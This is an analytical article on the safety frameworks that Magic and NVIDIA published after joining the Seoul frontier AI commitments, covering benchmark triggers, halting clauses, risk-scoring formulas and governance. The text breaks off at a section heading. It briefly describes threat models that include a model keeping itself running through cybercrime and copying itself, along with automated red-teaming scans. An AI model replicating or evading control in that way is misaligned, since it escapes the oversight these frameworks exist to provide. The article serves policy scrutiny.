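# Magic and NVIDIA: two later signatories of the Seoul AI safety commitments and the frameworks they published

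## What the Seoul commitments ask, and how Magic and NVIDIA came to join

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies to assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea co-hosted. The group included the large American developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon) as well as Samsung, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. On 7 February 2025 the UK government added the chip designer NVIDIA, the Chinese model developers MiniMax and 01.AI, and Magic, a small Californian start-up that builds AI for writing software.

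Every signatory promised to publish a safety framework setting out how it will assess severe risks from its models and keep those risks within limits. Magic and NVIDIA have each published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review by the risk-management organisation SaferAI, found twelve frameworks among the signatories and none from MiniMax or 01.AI.

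### The eight promises

The commitments consist of a preamble and eight numbered promises, grouped under three outcomes. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy made that September, has the full wording. The commitments define "frontier AI" as a general-purpose model or system that can do many kinds of task and at least matches the most advanced models in existence. The promises apply only to such models, so a company that builds none has promised rather little.

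Under the first outcome, companies identify, assess and manage risks. They undertake to:

- (I) assess the risks of a frontier model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, looking at what the model can do, where it will run and how well the safeguards work;
- (II) set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it, check how close a model is to them, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations;
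- (III) explain how they will find and apply mitigations, which are measures that lower a risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use or tightening security around it;
- (IV) lay down what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and go on developing or deploying it only if they judge that the residual risk (what remains after mitigations) would stay below that threshold;
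- (V) keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

The second outcome is accountability. Its one promise, VI, is to adhere to the first five, with internal governance, assigned roles and enough resources. The third outcome is transparency. Under promise VII, companies publish how they are carrying out the other promises, except where publication would raise risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Under promise VIII, they explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and other outsiders help assess the risks and check that companies follow their own frameworks.

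Under Promise IV, the strongest of the eight, the company will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

The risk of biological weapons shows how promises II to IV fit together. A company first describes a threat model, a particular way its AI could cause severe harm, such as by guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would pose that risk without stronger safeguards. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether the model can do things that would enable the harm, and so whether it has reached the threshold. If it has, the company applies mitigations and estimates the residual risk. If that risk is still too high, the company withholds the model or stops developing it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit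 that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, describes roughly this pattern in three frameworks that already existed, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Seoul text doesn't require the pattern. A company may base its thresholds on estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the deployment setting, provided that someone can tell whether a model has crossed them.

Promise III specifically mentions security for unreleased model weights as a mitigation. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. This matters particularly for NVIDIA because it gives away the weights of many of its models and can't recall them once others have downloaded them.

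The preamble also lists existing good practices that signatories affirm, including red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws), information sharing, rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images. Little of this was new in May 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) had already covered red-teaming and information sharing in similar terms. The Seoul commitments added the thresholds, the duty to stop, and a deadline. Companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

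### Legal status

The text describes the commitments as voluntary and provides for no penalty, auditor or body to hear complaints. The duty to stop depends on thresholds the company sets and a residual risk it estimates, so a signatory could in principle set its thresholds so high that promise IV never required it to stop. Promise II is the main guard against this, since outsiders can at least read the examples and reasoning and judge whether they are sensible. Companies may change their approach later, but they have promised to do so publicly and give reasons.

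Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models in the UK government's launch announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Some regulation now exists. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Neither law makes the Seoul commitments themselves legally binding, so a signatory outside the scope of both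 has no new legal duties.

### The two companies

Eric Steinberger and Sebastian De Ro founded Magic in 2022. According to Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, the company wants to automate AI research and code generation as a route to safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In Sequoia's interview *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, Steinberger describes the same aim and says he started the company after concluding that AGI was closer than he had thought. CapitalG, another investor, describes Magic on its page *Magic* as a public benefit corporation, meaning its charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit.

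Magic was tiny for a company with that goal. In *100M Token Context Windows*, posted on 29 August 2024, Magic reported having 23 people and 8,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chips that developers then used to train large models. It had just raised $320 million. McKay's *Magic Secures $320M Funding, Partners with Google Cloud for AI Supercomputers* also reports a $117 million round that February. Sources differ slightly on Magic's total funding. McKay put it at $465 million, as did TelecomTV's *Magic casts its AI spell with Google Cloud’s help*, which cites Magic's post, but a surviving copy of that post gives $515 million. Magic presumably revised the number afterwards.

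The post also shows roughly how far Magic was from the frontier. Magic specialized in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and its LTM-2-mini model could handle 100 million tokens (word fragments), or about ten million lines of code. Magic acknowledged that a separate prototype for editing software was several orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models and not yet good enough at writing code. A larger model was in training, and the promises Magic later signed about frontier AI concerned models it still hoped to have.

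NVIDIA, by contrast, dominates the design of the chips that other companies use to train and run AI. Magic is one of those companies. It was planning two more supercomputers on NVIDIA hardware, and an NVIDIA vice president contributed a quotation to the August announcement. But NVIDIA also trains its own models and releases them openly. METR's 2024 report cites the technical report on one of these, Nemotron-4 340B, in a passage on language models that generate training data for other models. NVIDIA has since announced a coalition with Mistral AI, Perplexity and others to build "open frontier models", according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models*. This is in some tension with NVIDIA's own safety framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which states that the company has no frontier models under development.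 The framework also defines the term more narrowly than the Seoul text does, counting only models that *exceed* the most advanced ones, while the Seoul text also includes models that match them.

### When each company published, and when it signed

Magic and NVIDIA were not among the sixteen companies that the two governments announced at Seoul. They joined later, but the order is easy to get wrong because the UK government's page is still dated 21 May 2024, although its list has since grown, and summaries often include all twenty companies among those that agreed "at Seoul".

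Magic wrote its framework, the AGI Readiness Policy, well before its name appeared on the list of signatories. The earliest dated mention is in *Import AI 378* (Clark, 2024), the 6 July 2024 issue of Jack Clark's newsletter. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that Magic had published the policy and had taken advice on it from METR. The exact publication date is unknown, but June or the first days of July seems likely because Clark was covering it as news. That would be a few weeks after the Seoul summit, though a date before the summit is possible. In November, METR evidently did not yet count Magic as a signatory, since it cited the policy in a footnote as "another relevant policy" alongside the three frameworks that Seoul signatories had published.

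No source dates Magic's agreement before the UK government listed it on 7 February 2025. The AGORA copy of 22 September 2024 has only the original sixteen names, and METR still referred to sixteen companies two months later. The update log of the government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has a one-line entry for 7 February about additional organisations, but does not name them. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified the four that afternoon. The government published the names on that date, but a company could have agreed privately before then.

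NVIDIA, by contrast, signed the commitments before publishing its framework, which apparently came out after the Paris summit. The evidence for the publication date is indirect. METR keeps a running web list of frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and one undated copy includes a draft from Elon Musk's company xAI but lists NVIDIA among the signatories that had not yet published. The file name of the xAI draft that METR links to includes the date 20 February 2025. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) includes NVIDIA's document, listed last, after xAI's. This suggests that NVIDIA first published its framework between about 20 February and the end of March 2025.

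I would not lean on the earlier of those two dates very hard.

 xAI may have posted an earlier version under another file name, and METR's list may have lagged behind NVIDIA's website by days or weeks. The end of March is firmer. Copies of NVIDIA's document marked "Applicable from August 2025" can mislead here, because METR had already described a version five months earlier.

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still lists the same twelve companies, including Magic and NVIDIA. Of the other eight signatories, IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR does not count as frameworks of this kind, and six had published nothing.

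### Why they joined late

No stated reason has turned up from either company or either government, so any explanation is inference. The UK's log entry contains none. MLex asked the UK technology ministry, got no reply, and offered no explanation of its own in its report.

The approaching Paris summit is the best explanation for the date. Four companies joined the list together on the Friday before its Monday opening, and a host government has an interest in a longer list. In January, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already suggested that the summit might bring companies' practices closer together, and noted that seventeen Chinese companies had just signed domestic commitments much like the Seoul ones. Two of the four additions were Chinese. The summit does not explain why Magic and NVIDIA in particular were among the four.

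Signing required little new work from Magic, because the main thing a signatory had to produce was a framework, and Magic had had one for at least seven months. It had also said in its August post that it wanted to push for higher regulatory standards. Its absence from the original sixteen signatories in May 2024 is not very surprising, since the UK government presented them as the most significant AI companies in the world and Magic was a start-up with about two dozen staff. It is unknown whether anyone invited Magic at that point.

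NVIDIA's late signing is harder to explain. NVIDIA develops models, which gives it a reason to sign, but it was already doing so in mid-2024, so this doesn't explain the delay. Its main business doesn't explain it either, since Samsung, another hardware company, signed at the start. MLex mentioned that NVIDIA's share price had fallen sharply in the preceding weeks, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly did not need the most powerful chips, but it drew no link to the signing, and there is no evidence of one. NVIDIA may have seen little downside to signing, since it believed it was not building frontier models.

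## How Magic's AGI Readiness Policy is meant to work

Magic wrote its AGI Readiness Policy before it had a frontier model, so the policy has two stages. While its models are well behind the best, Magic only has to track their scores on coding tests. When a score passes a set level, Magic must have dangerous capability evaluations ready. It then tests for four threat models and, depending on the results, applies mitigations or stops work. In its March 2025 comparison of companies' policies, METR noted that Magic and xAI rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most other companies.

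### The trigger

The public test is LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. A model's score is the share of problems it solves. Magic's threshold is 50%, measured at the end of a training run. Magic also tracks private coding benchmarks with their own thresholds. METR quotes no figures for those, and it is unclear from the quoted wording whether a model has to pass every threshold or just one.

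Once a model passes, Magic must add a full set of dangerous capability evaluations and planned mitigations to the policy before any "substantial" further development and before releasing the model to the public. If adequate evaluations don't exist by then, Magic must halt further model development until they do.

That halt is the most demanding part of the policy. The other companies' halting clauses in METR's comparison mostly apply when a company has found a dangerous capability and can't control it. Magic promised to stop earlier, before it knew whether the capability was there. The promise also gives Magic a practical reason to build the evaluations on time, since a delay would idle its engineers and expensive chips.

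Magic's policy is less strict about when to measure. Magic promised to act on scores at the end of a training run, whereas Amazon's framework provides for evaluations during training. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR quoted that March, called for evaluations before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) more than doubled. A single large run could raise the score of one of Magic's models from well under 50% to well over it before the policy required Magic to check.

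Before Magic publicly deploys a model that beats the current frontier of coding performance, it must also test the model for dangerous capabilities and make sure its protections are sufficient. This standard rises as the world's best model improves, while the 50% threshold changes only if Magic's board changes it.

### The four threat models

Magic describes a level of capability for each threat model at which it would need strong mitigations. It calls these levels illustrative.

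- **Cyberoffense.** The model is effective in real attacks. Magic gives three examples: the model cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, either for finding new zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) or for breaking critical infrastructure; it helps someone reach classified information held by a major government; or it gives a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing, a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.
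- **AI research and development.** The model dramatically speeds up the growth of effective compute, or can in effect replace high-level machine learning researchers.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation.** Given its own weights and prompted to do so, the model could keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies of itself.
- **Biological weapons assistance.** With the model's help, a malicious non-expert can synthesize a viable pandemic agent, or an expert can synthesize a novel biological threat.

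The cyber examples are the most concrete, since they specify an attacker, a budget and a result, but Magic gives no baseline for the tenfold saving. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar level, an order-of-magnitude cut in the cost of a serious attack, and states that the comparison is with an attacker using 2024 AI tools. Magic's evaluators would have to decide what tools the expert already has, and assuming good ones would make the threshold much harder to reach.

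"Dramatically" has the same problem in the AI research level. Anthropic tried to quantify a similar threshold, but Magic gives no number. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and set its threshold at two years of such growth within one year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). The research threshold is also awkward for Magic because automating AI research is the company's stated goal. If Magic succeeds, it will reach the threshold, so it should plan for the strong mitigations from the start.

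Of the twelve policies in the threat-model table of METR's December 2025 edition, only Magic's lists autonomous replication by name, though several others cover loss of control or advanced autonomy. Magic's level for this threat is based on what a model could do if asked, so a model could reach it without any tendency to escape on its own.

Magic is more tentative about biology, which it lists as "potentially" a concern. That is understandable for a company building a coding model, although its level for biology is close to those of the larger developers.

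### What happens after the evaluations

If Magic sees evidence that its models are proficient in any of these areas, it must tighten security with two measures from a 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research institute. It must make its weights and code extremely difficult for non-state attackers, and eventually states, to steal, and restrict who inside the company can access the training systems, code and weights. Magic sensibly argues that security deserves particular emphasis because training a model to refuse harmful requests, or monitoring its output, only helps while Magic controls the model.

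RAND's report grades security by the attackers it should stop. Level 3 should defeat cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 should defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions. Google DeepMind names a RAND level for each of its cyber, biological and AI research thresholds. In the passages METR quotes, Magic names no level and promises protection against states only "eventually". The timing is also a weakness. Magic promises the extra security when it observes dangerous proficiency, but by then it already has a model worth stealing, and later hardening could not reverse a theft.

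Magic gives two examples of deployment mitigations. It will train models to refuse requests for help in causing harm, such as requests for cybersecurity exploits. It may also run automated filters, called classifiers, on a model's outputs, possibly including those its own staff see. If the evaluations show danger, Magic must have deployment mitigations in place before it makes the model widely available.

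If the risk under any threat model passes a "red-line", Magic must take safety measures that include, in the worst case, delaying or pausing development until it has mitigated or contained the capability. The red lines seem to be the levels described above, but Magic called those levels illustrative, and the quoted passages contain no other definition.

METR counts Magic's policy among those with conditions for halting development, but not among those with conditions for halting deployment. That seems a little harsh, since barring a model from wide use without mitigations does halt its wide release. METR may have been looking for an explicit promise to withhold a model when mitigations fail. Magic's clause requires mitigations but does not specify how well they must work.

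### Who is responsible

Magic's engineering team runs the coding benchmarks, possibly with outside advisers. If the team sees evidence that a model has passed the thresholds, it must tell the company's leadership and board of directors immediately. Magic also promised to appoint a staff member to report to the board every quarter on the company's progress in implementing the policy and its models' benchmark scores.

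The board must approve any change to the thresholds or benchmarks, with input from external security and AI safety advisers. Magic expected it might raise the LiveCodeBench threshold if public evidence emerged that more capable models could spread freely without significant catastrophic risk.

This is a reasonable amount of structure for a company of about two dozen people, but the people who build a model also take the measurements used to decide whether their work should stop. In the passages METR quotes, reports go no further than the board. Advisers have input on changes, but nobody outside the company has a veto or a duty to check the scores.

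### What Magic left to write later

Much of the second stage did not exist when Magic published the policy. The biggest gap was the dangerous capability evaluations, which Magic committed to develop with expert input before deploying frontier coding models. It also promised to publish a full set of deployment mitigations by the time it finished implementing the policy, and acknowledged that it would probably need other kinds besides refusal and monitoring. The policy also said that Magic would appoint the person reporting to the board.

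METR's December 2025 edition included several other companies' revised frameworks but still quoted Magic's promises about evaluations and mitigations in their original form. So readers can judge only the policy's trigger and stated intentions, because it does not include the tests that would determine whether a model is dangerous.

### A worked example

Suppose Magic finishes training a model that scores 52% on LiveCodeBench, and its dangerous capability evaluations are only half built. Assume too that this score is enough by itself to set off the policy. Magic then owes the following, in this order:

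1. The engineering team tells the leadership and the board at once.
2. Magic halts further model development, because adequate evaluations are not ready.
3. It finishes the evaluations for the four threat models and writes them into the policy, together with the planned mitigations. Only then may it resume substantial development or release the model publicly.
4. It tests the model. The policy spells out this duty for a model that beats the coding frontier. For one that doesn't, the duty is implied, since there would be little point in halting work to build tests and then not using them.
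5. If the tests show proficiency in a threat model, Magic tightens security and puts deployment mitigations in place before wide release.
6. If the risk passes a red line, Magic takes stronger measures, up to pausing development until it has dealt with the capability.

Magic keeps a good deal of discretion. It decides when the evaluations are "adequate", which determines how long the halt in step 2 lasts. It also decides what counts as "substantial" development and "wide" use, so a limited release to a few customers might escape the mitigation requirement, though step 3 would still prohibit public deployment. Magic chooses the experts, the level of security and, in practice, where the red lines are.

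The board could also respond to the 52% score by raising the threshold to 60%. It would have to hear from outside advisers first, and raising the threshold to avoid a halt would look bad, because the policy's stated reason for raising it is public evidence of safety. But the quoted text doesn't require the advisers to agree or rule out a change after the model has been scored.

### Is a coding benchmark a good trigger?

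The main argument for this approach is cost. Anyone can run LiveCodeBench automatically, while a serious test for biological risk may involve expert-written questions and trials that measure how much a model helps novices. A small company whose models are far behind the frontier would learn little from such tests, since larger developers have already tested stronger models. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers behind the frontier, similarly calls for low-cost evaluations at first and more thorough ones once a model is no longer "pre-frontier". The EU's code of practice also allows lighter evaluations at set trigger points, but it requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market.

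A numerical trigger is also hard to dispute. A company can convince itself that a model isn't dangerous, but it can't easily deny that a score of 52% is above a 50% threshold. Outsiders with access to the model can check the public benchmark score too, but in practice they get access only after release, when the halt should already have happened. They can't check the private benchmarks at all.

However, scores on programming contests are only a proxy for danger. They are a fairly good proxy for cyberoffense and AI research, which both depend on writing code, and a somewhat worse one for autonomous replication, which also takes planning and persistence over long periods. They are a poor proxy for biology, because a model could become useful to a weapons maker after training on more biology text, with no change in its coding score. Magic's narrow focus on code makes this less likely, but if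 it happened, the policy would not lead Magic to detect it until the coding score rose for some other reason.

Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. Better prompts, tools or more computing time per problem can raise a model's score, so a model that gets 47% in a plain test might pass 50% with this help. METR calls this "capability elicitation" and found that seven of the twelve frameworks, not including Magic's, commit to it.

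The threshold's age also matters, because Magic evidently based the 50% on the scores of models available when it wrote the policy in mid-2024. The sentence that sets the threshold begins "Based on these scores". METR does not reproduce those scores, and no reliable figure for the best score at that time was found. But METR presents the clause as an example of a company postponing intensive evaluations until its models approach the frontier, so 50% was presumably near the best score at the time.

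Magic's threshold is now about forty points below the best reported score on LiveCodeBench. AGI Clock (2026), an anonymous tracking site, gave that score as 91.6% in June 2026, against 78% for human experts. The site takes its figures from another aggregator and names neither the model nor the set of problems, so the score is best treated as approximate. Scores from different dates are also not strictly comparable, because LiveCodeBench's maintainers keep adding new contest problems to test models on material published after their training, and later sets may be easier or harder. Magic's threshold, as quoted, doesn't specify which set to use. Even so, these uncertainties are unlikely to account for a gap this large.

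As the fixed threshold ages, the halt becomes more cautious, because models well behind the frontier now pass a threshold that once marked it. Magic would therefore have to build its evaluations sooner than the danger strictly required. The effect on testing before release is worse, because the fixed threshold and "the current frontier" probably meant much the same thing in 2024 but no longer do. Today a model scoring 70% would be past the threshold but far short of the frontier, so Magic would need to have evaluations, though its explicit promise to run them before public release would not apply.

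G42, an Emirati technology company, has a rule that holds up better over time. It presumes a model is below a danger threshold if the model scores lower on relevant benchmarks than an outside model that someone has evaluated and found to be definitively below that threshold. The comparison is therefore based on an actual safety finding, and the reference point rises as evaluators clear stronger models. The rule depends on others publishing good evaluations, which was not a safe assumption in mid-2024.

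Magic could also change the test, as its policy allows. Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* covers one possible candidate, MirrorCode, a set of long coding tasks that the research group built with METR. Long tasks seem closer than contest problems to what an automated researcher or attacker would have to do. Raising the 50% threshold would be harder to justify. Magic's own condition required evidence that models far above the threshold can spread safely. Such models now exist, but a high score on a programming test is not evidence that they can spread safely.

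## How NVIDIA's Frontier AI Risk Assessment classifies and scores a model

NVIDIA puts an AI product into a risk category while engineers are still designing it, then scores the individual hazards of the riskier products. Magic, by contrast, doesn't test a model for danger until it reaches a set coding score. NVIDIA already used its process for ordinary products, such as vision software for cars, and Simkin and colleagues describe how it would extend to frontier models.

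### Which models the framework covers

NVIDIA defines a frontier model more narrowly than the Seoul commitments do. Read literally, its definition covers only a model that surpasses all existing ones. A company could match the world's best developers for years without ever having a frontier model by NVIDIA's definition, although the Seoul commitments would still apply to its models.

NVIDIA can still use the general process on advanced models that fall outside the frontier definition, but only models that meet it require some extra measures, including stress tests against extreme scenarios and limits on fine-tuning (further training that changes how a finished model behaves). Since NVIDIA reported no frontier models in development, the parts of the framework closest to the Seoul commitments applied to none of its models.

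The framework covers four kinds of product: model files, containers (a model packaged with the software it needs to run), web services that run a model for users, and complete systems such as robots. It puts no conditions on who may buy NVIDIA's chips or what they may train with them. Simkin and colleagues mention the chips only as a way to speed up testing and data preparation. This omission doesn't break the Seoul commitments, which concern a company's own models, but it means the framework doesn't cover the business through which NVIDIA most influences frontier AI.

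### The model risk score

The preliminary assessment scores a model from 1 to 5 on each of three criteria: what it is for, what it can do, and how autonomously it operates. The highest score becomes the model risk (MR) score, which sets the level of oversight. Simkin and colleagues give these examples, which they say are not exhaustive.

| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Oversight |
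|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, or no particular industry | Object detection, recommendations, translation | Responds to requests through an interface | Engineers document test results |
| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Text generation, image and speech synthesis | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers document mitigations and results, with periodic review |
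| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment and a business unit leader's approval |
| MR5 | None listed | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that acts without user approval | Detailed assessment and an independent committee's approval |

An object detector that counts stock in a shop scores 1 on every criterion, so it is MR1. If a hospital uses the same detector to spot surgical instruments, the intended use scores 3 and the model becomes MR3. Taking the highest score is sensible because an average would let a harmless use offset a dangerous ability.

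General language models are harder to classify. "Text generation" is an MR2 capability, but a model that can write chemistry explanations, computer code and political speeches also seems to have many undefined capabilities, which would make it MR5. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B could fit either category. The category matters because engineers only have to record their test results at MR2, while a committee has to approve a detailed assessment at MR5. The highest-number rule points to MR5, as does Simkin and colleagues' description of MR5 in terms of undefined capabilities or high autonomy. But they also describe MR5 models as "frontier models", which would exclude a Nemotron model that trails the frontier.

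A specialised scientific model that designs new molecules for healthcare scores 3 on use and 3 on capability, so it needs periodic review but no approval from outside the engineering team. Some molecule-design tools could help a chemist make a poison, but they also would not count as frontier models because they aren't general-purpose.

NVIDIA concedes that such a simple scheme has known reliability problems, but it still prefers its three criteria to a threshold based on the computing power used in training. This is reasonable for a company with such varied products, since a small model in a car can do more damage than a large one that recommends films.

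The committee is less independent than its description suggests. The only example Simkin and colleagues give is NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee, which may well be independent of the team that built the model but is still part of the company.

### How a model can move from MR5 to MR4

Ordinary mitigations don't lower an MR score. The vision module of a self-driving car stays at MR3 even if its perception is perfect and it has backup systems, because a failure would still have serious consequences.

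Restricting what a model can be used for does lower the score. Simkin and colleagues describe the route from MR5 to MR4 in two steps:

1. NVIDIA defines the conditions in which the model is supposed to work, called its operational design domain, and evaluates the model within them.
2. It then adds technical restrictions that keep the model inside those conditions.

Suppose NVIDIA has a general-purpose assistant rated MR5. If NVIDIA turns it into a help service for one piece of engineering software, tests it on questions about that software, and blocks all other questions, the assistant qualifies for MR4. A business unit leader can then approve it without the committee.

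There is a good argument for the downgrade, since a hosted service that answers only questions about engineering software gives a would-be attacker much less than an open-ended assistant. But the underlying model keeps all its abilities, so the downgrade is justified only if the restrictions hold, and the person who judges whether they will hold may run the unit that wants to sell the product. The committee would be a better judge, but the framework does not require it to approve the downgrade.

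The route also makes little sense for a model whose weights NVIDIA gives away, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters. The requirement for a technical restriction should therefore rule out a downgrade in most such cases, though Simkin and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

Scores can also go up. If a transport model acquires a defence use, it moves from MR3 to MR4 and needs a business unit leader's approval before NVIDIA releases the new version. NVIDIA reassesses products after certain events, such as a significant modification or a severe incident, and also periodically, though it doesn't specify how often.

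### Scoring individual hazards

MR4 and MR5 models need a detailed assessment, and parts of it can apply to lower categories. Engineers describe the product and its intended use, identify hazards, score each one, choose mitigations and estimate the risk that remains. To find hazards, they can consult a repository that NVIDIA compiled from sources such as public databases of AI incidents. NVIDIA says it stores the relevant results in model cards, the information sheets that accompany its models.

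Simkin and colleagues give this formula for a hazard:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Engineers pick one value for each term:

| Term | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent 2 |
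| Predictability | Localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

A hazard that is harder to detect or predict gets a higher number for "detectability" or "predictability", the opposite of what the names suggest. The lowest possible score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

In the example in NVIDIA's template, a user enters an adversarial prompt and the model produces disinformation. NVIDIA applies three controls: a filter that lowers the frequency by blocking toxic prompts, a request limit that slows the onset, and a hidden watermark that makes the output easier to detect. The template gives only total scores, but the following values come close to them.

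- Before the controls, the hazard is highly probable, permanent, instantaneous, latent and uniform: 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) = 48.
- After them, it has a very low probability and a gradual onset, and is hard to detect rather than latent. Duration and predictability stay the same: 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 5.

Most of the improvement comes from the prompt filter, which alone cuts the score to a quarter. That is a very optimistic assumption. If the filter lowered the frequency by only one step, from high to medium, the final score would be 3 × 2.5 × 2 = 15, three times as high.

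All three controls also work outside the model, on its input, output or surrounding system, so someone running downloaded weights can remove the prompt filter and the request limit. Even if the watermark survives, the score returns to 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. NVIDIA acknowledges that it has fewer ways to reduce risk once a model can be downloaded, but its template has no separate score for that case.

The template gives an initial risk of 49, which the formula can't produce. Each bracket can only equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. With a frequency of 4, the brackets would have to multiply to 12.25, but the nearest possible products are 12 and 16, which give scores of 48 and 64. With a frequency of 3, the highest possible score is 48. The 49 may be a slip or a leftover from an older scale. One point makes no practical difference, but this is the framework's only example with numbers, and the mismatch suggests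 that nobody checked it against the formula.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula measures severity only by how long a hazard lasts and how quickly it begins, not by how many people it harms or how badly. If the other values match, a permanent fault that inconveniences ten customers gets the same score as one that kills a million people.

This can put hazards in the wrong order. The worst event the table allows is permanent, instantaneous, latent and random, and at a very low probability it scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A chatbot that often shows a line of gibberish for a second, at random moments, has a fault that is frequent, transient, instantaneous, easy to detect and random. That fault scores 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 25, so an engineer who followed the scores would fix it first.

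A pandemic started with a model's help might score lower still, because outbreaks build gradually. If its probability is rated very low, its effect permanent and its onset gradual, it scores at most 1 × (2 + 0.5) × 4 = 10.

The frequency scale makes this worse because it weights high probability only four times as much as very low probability, while the actual probabilities of two hazards can differ by a factor of a million. NVIDIA doesn't say what probabilities the four labels stand for, so a one-in-a-thousand event and a one-in-a-billion event could both get a 1.

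Simkin and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They argue that because people perceive risk differently, the exact score for one hazard reveals little, and comparing relative levels across models and types of risk is far more useful. This would answer a complaint that a score of 16 should be 18, but not the problem with the gibberish, where the relative scores are wrong.

NVIDIA's other, better answer is to also stress-test frontier models against extreme but plausible scenarios. It accepts that the standard approach suits models with known capabilities and a known use, and that frontier models may carry speculative risks. Good stress tests could catch a catastrophic ability that the formula underrates. However, the framework doesn't explain how a bad result would change the score, or whether it would stop a release.

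The scores have no cut-off either. NVIDIA compares the residual risk with the initial risk, which shows how much the controls helped but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Simkin and colleagues link a model's MR score to a maximum permissible harm, but they give no number for it. If controls reduce a disinformation hazard's score from 48 to 15, the framework doesn't specify whether 15 is low enough.

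### Hazards and tests for frontier models

NVIDIA names four hazards that frontier models may present:

- cyberattacks, including the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- persuasion and manipulation, such as disinformation campaigns;
- discrimination at scale.

NVIDIA describes each in about a line, without specifying who the attacker is, how much help the model would have to give, or what level of ability would be intolerable. Magic's illustrative levels are much more specific. METR's March and December 2025 editions both list nine companies whose frameworks contain capability thresholds, and NVIDIA is not among them.

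The list also omits autonomous replication and automated AI research, which is one of the three threat models that METR found most often. Autonomy does raise a model's MR score, and NVIDIA suggests restricting a model's ability to set itself new goals, carry out long tasks or use tools. These controls are useful for a model that might act unsafely by itself, but they do less to address a model that helps human researchers build dangerous successors.

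Simkin and colleagues name several public benchmarks for testing models. They list TruthfulQA, FEVER and GLUE as measures of false or misleading content, though GLUE is a general test of language understanding. BBQ and BOLD test for biased language. WMDP, the benchmark most relevant to weapons, tests for hazardous knowledge. NVIDIA also suggests adapting MBPP, a coding benchmark, to test for malicious code, and MoleculeNet to test whether a model can generate toxic compounds, but someone still has to build both of these tests.

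The framework sets no pass mark for any benchmark, so it would not require any particular response even if a model answered nearly every WMDP question correctly. NVIDIA admits that few public benchmarks directly measure frontier risks, and that benchmarks go out of date and can miss new kinds of failure. It therefore adds red-teaming by human experts, who also attack each safeguard separately.

NVIDIA also runs Garak, an open-source scanner that tries many known attacks on a language model and reports which ones work. The company calls Garak a highest-priority assessment before release. Because the scanner is automatic, engineers can repeat it with each new version and cover far more attacks than people could by hand. But Garak mostly measures how easily an attacker can get past a model's defences. The named tools barely address whether the model could then give real help with a pathogen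 or a cyberattack.

### Weight access, pausing and withdrawal

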